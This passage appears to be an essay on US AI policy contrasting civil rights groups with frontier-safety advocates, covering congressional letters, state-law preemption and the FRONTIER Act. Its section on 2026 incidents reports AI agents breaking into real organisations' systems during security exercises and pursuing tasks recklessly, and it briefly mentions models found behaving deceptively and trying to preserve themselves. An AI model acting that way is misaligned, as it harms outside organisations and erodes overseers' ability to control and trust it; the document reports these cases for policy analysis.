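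Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on existential risk would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy and lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. She gave the example of a licensing system for advanced AI, which she thought would entrench the few companies able to comply. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the AI Bill of Rights, said Congress has so little time for technology that "we get one shot" before it stops paying attention. If so, time spent on existential risk would leave less for present harms.

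Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or choose which offices fellows joined. In a 2022 document that Politico had found, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, argued that licensing rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies and spare smaller ones.

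Politico established who was paying for staff, but that is far from showing that a civil rights bill lost time or votes because of those staff. Others were also spending much larger sums to influence Congress. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) compares the fellowships with the nearly $69 million that five big technology companies spent on federal lobbying in 2022. Congress has since passed neither a licensing system nor the AI Civil Rights Act.

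The limited data on attention and funding in 2023 also provide little support for the critics' case. Biden's executive order covered bias as well as frontier models. Search interest in AI ethics held steady or grew, as Swoboda and colleagues point out. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave Joy Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, $1.33 million over three years, after giving it $570,000 over five years in 2021. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

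We can't tell from this what would have happened without the talk of extinction, because ChatGPT had raised interest in everything to do with AI. But the money for the two causes seems to have come from different donors, and Moskovitz would probably not have given Horizon's $3 million to the Algorithmic Justice League instead. It is more plausible that talk of extinction diverted the time of legislators and officials, but nobody has measured that. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with extreme dangers, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers replied that other international bodies were already working on bias and misinformation. The distraction argument matters most for legislators' and officials' time, where it is unproven, so the coalition was probably wise to leave it out.

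### "Speculative" in 2023 and in 2026

The coalition had a good case for calling existential threats speculative. The main argument that AI poses such threats, as Swoboda and colleagues set it out, starts from the difficulty of specifying exactly what people want from an AI system. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep itself running and to acquire resources. A system much more capable than people might therefore successfully resist correction. Engineers had seen simple examples of the first problem, but the rest was reasoning about machines that did not exist. Estimates of the risk were opinions. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent probability to outcomes such as human extinction.

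Nearly two years later, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee drew the same contrast in *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a hearing that May. It compared the "concrete, common risks" of decision software with frontier risks that were "for the moment, speculative and remote". The concrete risks went beyond discrimination. For example, a sepsis-prediction tool used at hundreds of hospitals had missed two-thirds of cases. But the committee also warned that the consequences of frontier risks could be "catastrophic or even existential", and noted that some researchers had found models behaving deceptively and trying to preserve themselves. It asked how the legislature should weigh the two kinds of risk but did not answer the question.

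The incidents of 2026 involved agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. The models tended to dismiss signs that their targets were real and pursued the task recklessly, and the company's tests before release had not led it to expect anything so severe. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight, and it agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations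 receive warnings* (2026).

Small-scale loss of control is now documented, mostly by the companies themselves. AI systems acted on outsiders without their consent, in ways the developers did not want. Extinction remains a forecast. For a break-in during a security exercise to lead to extinction, a system would have to pursue an aim well beyond its task and keep people from stopping it, and Anthropic saw neither. It also isn't clear whether such behavior is becoming more or less common. In simulated reruns of the worst incident, newer Claude models took harmful actions less often, though still at rates that Anthropic called concerning. Most of the argument for existential risk could reasonably be called speculative in 2023, but by late 2026 that description fits only its later steps.

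### How much should an uncertain disaster count?

Frontier-safety advocates have never accepted that a harm must be certain before it can come first. Price and Connelly had argued against *Nature* that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it needs to be to deserve attention. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) put a rough number on this rule. He compares AI with commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could kill everyone.

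The reasoning rests on expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose that one programme would certainly save 1,000 lives, while another would lower the probability of human extinction by some amount *d*. With about 8 billion people alive, the second programme saves *d* × 8 billion lives on average. The two are equal when

*d* = 1,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 8 million.

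Anything that lowers the risk by more than that does better than the certain programme. If the risk is 5 per cent, cutting it to 4.9 per cent would save 8 million lives on average, not counting future generations. On these numbers, insisting on certainty would be a serious mistake.

A budget is justified by *d*, the amount by which it lowers the risk, but nobody knows whether a given frontier law lowers the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point or not at all. Obermeyer's team could measure how much bias it had removed from the hospital algorithm, whereas nobody can measure how much a law has reduced the risk of extinction.

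Price does discuss Pascal's mugging, the related objection that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block anything by describing a big enough disaster. He answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. That is true, but it makes his argument depend heavily on the experts who supply them. His rule also covers only which risks deserve discussion, not which should come first. It therefore works well against *Nature*'s editors, who wanted people to stop talking about doomsday, but less well against the coalition, which only gave it a lower priority.

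Someone who thinks in terms of rights will object to adding up expected losses at all. Mary Louis had a claim not to lose a flat because of a faulty score. Her claim was against the companies that had used the score on her, and a tiny improvement in everyone's chances of survival does not settle it. If we compare expected losses, hers is one entry in a total, and a large enough loss elsewhere can always outweigh it. Civil rights law mostly doesn't allow this kind of trade-off. An employer can defend a screening test by showing that the job requires it, but not by showing that the money it saved went to a good cause.

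This is probably the best argument for the civil rights framing, and the coalition didn't use it when it compared the two harms. But the people a catastrophe would kill also have rights, arguably including a right not to have others gamble with their lives. Enforcing rights also costs money. A rights-based view can rule out trading away protection from discrimination for a lower risk of extinction, but it helps much less in deciding whether the next ten investigators should work on tenant screening or on frontier models.

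### Which safeguards serve both aims?

The coalition's hope of preventing "tomorrow's crisis" resembles what Swoboda and colleagues call the Argument from Human Frailty. According to this argument, AI can only cause a disaster through human failings such as careless design, overconfidence or weak regulation. Society has good reasons to correct those failings anyway, so it need not spend much on scenarios about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues agree that correcting them would reduce many serious risks, but they doubt the conclusion because someone may have to study a possible disaster to learn which failings would lead to it.

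Some present safeguards carry over to frontier models better than others. Independent auditing carries over fairly well as an institution, because an auditor needs legal access to the system, independence from the company and freedom to publish, whether the subject is a hiring program or a frontier model. The tests are different. An auditor of a hiring program compares pass rates between groups, while an auditor of a frontier model tries to extract dangerous help from it or watches what an agent does when its task has no legitimate solution. Anthropic's failure to foresee its incidents is a good argument for outside auditors, though they could have missed the problem too.

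Incident reporting can also serve both aims, but OpenAI's disclosures show why companies should not run it alone. In September 2026, the company published six incidents under its own new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Four more followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI classed two of the new incidents as "critical", yet months passed before it discovered or disclosed them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). A legal duty to report would stop companies from choosing what to publish, but a deadline that runs from discovery does nothing about incidents they have not noticed. Discrimination is even harder to notice, because the pattern appears only across many decisions about applicants. A reporting law that covered both kinds of harm would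 have to make companies keep records of those decisions and check them.

Liability gives a company a reason to be careful about either kind of harm. The coalition wants developers to be liable for discrimination, and they could likewise be liable when an AI agent breaks into a hospital's records. Liability deters less as the damage grows, because no company could pay for a pandemic and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

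Bias tests are of almost no use for assessing catastrophic risks. A pass-rate ratio of 0.6 between two groups is useful evidence about a hiring program, but it doesn't show whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The coalition's claim about tomorrow's crisis is therefore much stronger for the institutions it wants than for the bias tests it cares most about.

Researchers on the two sides seldom build safeguards together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. They also describe the two fields' standards of testing as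 "almost entirely disjoint", with safety researchers trying to provoke catastrophic failures and ethics researchers auditing for bias.

Their other headline result is weaker than it looks. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the camps, which Roytburg and Miller read as a sign of fragility. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide. About half of the authors they mapped had keywords from both fields in their papers. That is weak evidence of working in both fields, but the separation is still less complete than the 83 per cent figure suggests.

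Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the content of 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, many of them from laboratories' websites. A language model scored each paper for how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns, and the researchers checked 272 of the results by hand. Their agreement with the model was only moderate at first and improved after they reconsidered their own scores in light of its reasons, a procedure that somewhat favours the model. They classed 95.4 per cent of papers as disengaged from the other field. Of the remaining 163, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to bridge them and 32 attacked the other side's position. Such attacks appeared in 1.48 per cent of ethics papers and 0.34 per cent of safety papers.

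Much of this is ordinary specialisation, since a paper on mortgage bias need not discuss rogue agents. The gaps in the few papers that tried to bridge the divide are more telling. None of the 59 dealt with making models robust against attack, which about a fifth of the disengaged papers covered. Yet Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that both fields, working separately, study auditing, misuse and the lack of adequate governance. Public oversight, which includes audits and incident reporting, came up in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from safety but only one of the 21 from ethics. That is unfortunate, because independent audits are among the coalition's main demands.

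## When did civil rights groups and frontier-safety advocates compete, and when did they work together?

In late 2023, civil rights and frontier-safety advocates in Washington were competing for seats in the same meetings. They lobby the same few congressional offices, so they can't ignore each other as easily as AI ethics and AI safety researchers, who can do so for years.

### The Insight Forums

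Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of closed-door sessions for senators called AI Insight Forums, and Maya Wiley attended the first on 13 September 2023. Haddad (2023), in *Maya Wiley, President and CEO of the Leadership Conference*, a podcast interview from two days later, introduces Wiley as one of only four advocates among 24 guests, in a room with Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. According to the host's summary, Wiley complained that Musk had grabbed "the headlines and sound bites" by predicting the end of civilisation while ignoring AI's other dangers, though only the quoted words are certainly hers. The complaint is closer to the distraction argument than anything in the coalition's own documents, but it was about Musk and press coverage rather than safety researchers or legislation.

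A month later, 87 organisations wrote to Congress to try to influence the remaining forums. In their letter, which Human Rights Watch (2023) published in *US: Congress must regulate artificial intelligence to protect rights*, they welcomed the presence of "some key civil society representatives" at the first forum and asked that future ones centre on harms already happening. They listed hiring tools that shut out disabled and older applicants, wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches, fraud with faked audio, and the energy and water that large models consume. "The risks posed by AI are not theoretical," they wrote. They didn't mention extinction, but most readers in October 2023 would have understood this as a contrast with extinction risk.

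Sen. Chuck Schumer devoted the eighth forum, on 6 December, to those risks, under the title "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office, lists guests including Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement in May, and Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that people could lose control of advanced AI. Janet Haven, who ran Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, was also a guest.

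Haven (2023), in *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, told the senators that doomsday scenarios "should not distract Congress" from the harms Americans were already suffering. Haven accepted that the possibility was "important to take into account", but thought that no evidence justified making it the main concern. The statement Bengio had signed put extinction from AI on a level with nuclear war. Haven rejected that comparison because the politicians who tried to prevent nuclear war had clear evidence of what the weapons did to people, and nobody had equivalent evidence about AI. That was true, but a government that waits for equally good evidence of a loss of control may get it only when the disaster happens.

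Haven also wrote that hypothetical threats from AI are "by definition, unprovable and unfalsifiable". But her own statement praises researchers who had tested one such threat, that generative AI could help to create new poisons and bioweapons. She also said that a machine that finds and attacks weaknesses in critical infrastructure belonged to "the realm of thought experiments". But in April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose skill at finding such weaknesses led the White House to order a programme for evaluating frontier models before release.

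Haven's positive proposal is better, and more specific than the coalition's promise about "tomorrow's crisis". She wanted Congress to require testing before deployment, impact assessments and human oversight for the systems already in use. She argued that the same requirements would help discover new threats, including an AI system that hijacks infrastructure. She added that the power to refuse to use an AI system protects people from a bad benefits algorithm and is also essential to anyone worried about extinction.

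Frontier-safety advocates also want institutions in place before the danger arrives, but different ones. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) and a self-described "AI safety guy", makes their case in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He argues that AI might have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. In his view, only the federal government could handle regulation on that scale, and it should start now because it cannot acquire the expertise in a few months. Bullock's regulators would learn by examining frontier models, whereas Haven's would learn mostly from software for hiring, policing and health care, and bias tests carry over poorly to frontier models.

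### The Senate roadmap

Schumer and three other senators published their conclusions in a roadmap on 15 May 2024. In a polite response from Wiley, the Leadership Conference called the roadmap "a first small step" and welcomed its support for data privacy and for giving workers a say in AI policy, but complained that its focus on innovation and industry "overshadows the real-world harms". The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which had signed the coalition's comments to the White House the year before, was much harsher. In *Legislation Needed Now to Prevent Discrimination and Other Harms*, its president, Damon Hewitt, compared the roadmap to a treadmill, with "lots of energy expended, but little forward movement". The committee pointed out that the senators had left out policing, criminal justice and immigration enforcement.

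The two organisations wanted much the same things. But the Lawyers' Committee had published its own model bill five months earlier and judged the roadmap against it, while Wiley spoke for more than 240 organisations and probably had more reason to stay open to further talks. Neither blamed people who worry about extinction. In Wiley's account, civil rights had lost out to the promotion of industry, which doesn't fit the view that concern about existential risk pushed civil rights off the agenda.

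### The ten-year freeze

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing, for ten years, almost any law "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. When federal law overrides state law, it is called preemption, and this was an extreme form of it. Congress usually replaces the state laws with a federal rule, but this bill would have put almost nothing in their place.

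The wording threatened both camps, since frontier laws apply to models and civil rights laws mostly apply to automated decisions. Civil rights groups stood to lose existing state laws on facial recognition and Colorado's broad law against algorithmic discrimination. No state had yet passed a frontier law like California's SB 53, so frontier-safety advocates were mainly defending states' ability to pass one.

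Civil rights groups and frontier-safety advocates mostly wrote separate letters. On 21 May, 77 groups sent the first to congressional leaders, led by the children's advocates Common Sense Media and Fairplay, the Young People's Alliance, and Encode, a group founded by young activists that also campaigns for frontier rules. The passages that Common Sense Media (2025) published concern sexualised AI companions, social media algorithms and whistleblower protection, of which only the last has much to do with frontier safety.

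The Leadership Conference sent its own letter to senators in June, which Axios reported on the 12th in *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025). *The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate* has 60 signatories, counting the coalition itself. They include the NAACP, the ACLU, the Innocence Project and several unions, but not Encode or the other main frontier-safety groups. The letter describes harms the coalition usually cites, such as landlords' software that rejects qualified Black and Latino renters and systems that cut disabled people off from benefits. It reports that six of the seven people known to have been misidentified by facial recognition were Black. The coalition warned that the moratorium could also obstruct general civil rights and consumer laws, and told senators that no edits could make it acceptable.

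Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn tried anyway with a version that cut the freeze to five years and exempted child safety and other general laws, provided these did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. On 30 June, more than 130 signatories objected in a third letter that laws written for AI burden AI by design. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington group that works on frontier risk among other things, were among the four lead signatories, and the Future of Life Institute signed too. The signatories wrote about children and about musicians whose voices AI can copy, and gave no sign that several of them were worried about human extinction.

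The NAACP and the American Association of People with Disabilities signed both June letters. The Leadership Conference did not sign the 30 June letter, so the two sides campaigned more in parallel than together. The Senate removed the freeze on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, a result that, for once, everyone who wanted AI regulated had wanted. The letters don't fully explain the vote, because both Republican and Democratic states had also objected to the freeze.

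Republicans soon revived preemption by trying to attach it to the annual defence bill. Shortly afterwards, in November 2025, a new group of organisations opposed it in a letter to congressional leaders, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). Congress left preemption out of the bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to challenge state AI laws, threatened states' broadband money and singled out laws on algorithmic discrimination. An executive order can't override state law by itself, so Trump also asked advisers to draft legislation that would.

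The heads of eight civil rights organisations responded in a joint statement, which the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law published. In it, Wiley said that the coalition would not accept the loss of state and local rules "while there are no federal safeguards to speak of". That condition would have allowed a deal in which Congress replaced state laws with good federal ones, but seven months later the coalition was asking Congress to exclude preemption altogether.

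### The bargain in the Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which did offer something in return for preemption. Obernolte had wanted preemption for years, and Trahan had wanted more oversight of AI. According to Bullock, Trahan agreed to the compromise because of Mythos. The bill would have required frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. Independent auditors, licensed by a federal agency given $100 million a year, would have checked whether the companies' precautions were good enough. For three years, states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still have regulated how companies use them.

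Nothing in this trade was meant for the civil rights groups. "Leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable," said Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, the vice president in charge of the Leadership Conference's Center. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* quoted her in its coverage of a press conference that ARI hosted. Montoya-Boyer warned that faulty systems would cause people to lose jobs, homes and health care, or go to jail.

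ARI then made the civil rights case in detail. *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* argues that the line between development and use is an illusion. A company that uses a model can't see the training data or change the model's weights, so only the developer can fix a biased model. The evidence of discrimination also often "lives in records only developers control". On this view, a state that is allowed to regulate only the use of AI has lost most of its power over discrimination.

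ARI overstates this. An employer can compare the pass rates of Black and white applicants without seeing the program's code, and can change the cut-off score or stop using the program. The draft also exempted generally applicable laws, which should have protected ordinary state bans on job discrimination. But the argument is right about the last step of a disparate impact case, where applicants need to show a less discriminatory alternative. Only the developer can easily build one, and applicants would have trouble proving one exists without the developer's records.

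Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly have overridden Colorado's law on automated decisions, which had already replaced a stronger one, and some of California's privacy rules on the same subject. He expected judges to look at a law's effect rather than its label, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. California had instead banned the sale of certain meat, and the Court struck down the ban because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses. By the same logic, a state rule that companies can obey only by training their models differently is a rule about development. Another commentator, in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, called the draft's preemption clause "extremely narrow". No earlier preemption law contains the clause's phrase "specifically regulating", so both readings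 are guesses, though Bullock's is based on precedents.

On 18 June, more than 130 organisations opposed the draft in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). This letter joined the two causes much more closely than the 2025 letters had. The signatories wrote that stopping a model from helping someone build a bioweapon requires a company to train it not to, and that the same is true of stopping an algorithm from denying loans because of race. Data & Society, the Latino civil rights organisation UnidosUS and the frontier-safety group Alliance for Secure AI signed the letter, but the Leadership Conference, ARI and Encode did not.

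Bullock also opposed the draft as written, but he wanted to fix it. He called it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet and proposed that it preempt only the state laws it replaced, which were California's, New York's and Illinois's rules on catastrophic risk. He also wanted a clear penalty for companies that ignored their auditors and stronger protection for whistleblowers, who under the draft could safely report broken laws but not dangers that were legal. He predicted that if preemption were narrowed this way, the great majority of the AI safety community would support the bill or at least stop opposing it.

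A narrower preemption clause would have removed the threat to state civil rights laws, but it would not have met the Center's objection. Montoya-Boyer objected partly to what the bill left out, and the narrower clause would not have added bias tests or a right to sue. The two sides opposed the same draft for different reasons, so they would have split as soon as its sponsors conceded one point.

### A civil rights letter and a frontier bill

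Civil rights groups and frontier-safety advocates had earlier found some common ground on labour. Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) reports that 40 organisations asked Congress in spring 2026 to put workers at the centre of AI legislation. ARI, Encode and Data & Society signed alongside unions, and the Future of Life Institute signed later. The signatories warned about discrimination as well as lost livelihoods.

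The Leadership Conference's letter to House Democrats on 16 July had 30 signatories. The Leadership Conference made demands on liability, bias testing and privacy, and also asked for money to retrain workers and for no preemption of any kind. It cited a poll it had commissioned in which 75 per cent of respondents wanted companies to prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing did not discriminate. Most signatories were civil rights groups and unions. ARI also signed, although the letter included no requests on frontier risk. Encode and the Future of Life Institute did not sign.

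A week later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of their frontier rules, with narrower preemption and stronger audits, as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would require developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and taken in more than $50 million, to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. For the largest companies, licensed assessors would also judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. This test is close to the expected-loss reasoning that Price defended and quite unlike the approach of civil rights law. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, and the definition does not include discrimination.

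Frontier-safety advocates welcomed the new bill. In *What They're Saying*, a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Bullock calls it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, describes it as "meaningfully better" than the draft. The release quotes no civil rights organisation, but this is weak evidence of what such groups thought, since a politician's office chooses whom to quote. Public Knowledge, a technology policy group that had signed the Leadership Conference's letter in 2025, opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill. ARI took a middle position. Its response, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objected that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Only a week earlier, the coalition had asked for no preemption at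 all, so even the narrower version fell short of its demands.

Some of the coalition's allies were moving towards frontier safety for their own reasons. The consumer group Public Citizen, another signatory of the July letter, published an open letter on 31 July after an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) calls the episode a "historic inflection point" and demands binding standards for frontier companies. Public Citizen was now asking for much of what frontier-safety advocates want.

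On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump about the federal process for reviewing frontier models, which he had set up by executive order in June. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asks the White House to release the framework for those reviews and develop it openly. This demand is far more modest than those of July. The civil rights letter asked Congress to create new liability for companies, while this one asked the president to publish the rules of a voluntary programme. Transparency is easier to agree on than who should be able to sue, which may be why ARI could describe the signatories as a "cross-ideological coalition" in *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House to Make AI Framework* (2026).

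### Congress after the November elections

Congress has not yet acted on either set of demands. The FRONTIER Act was still before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was working on another bill with Cruz and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. Semafor reported that it was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it would deal with "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", an even narrower scope. Any bill that has not passed by early January will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress.

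Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith and two colleagues (2026) think the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the variety of state laws. But Trump can veto bills Congress passes, and Democrats would need Republican votes to override him. Londono (2026) welcomes this in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, and expects the threat of a veto to favour light regulation.

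A Democratic Congress could give civil rights groups hearings and perhaps a place in a larger bill, but Trump would be much more likely to sign a law that addressed only catastrophic risk. Frontier rules already have Republican sponsors in the House, and the administration has taken some of the dangers seriously since Mythos. The coalition's main demand, however, is for disparate impact liability, a doctrine Trump has spent much of this term removing from federal policy.
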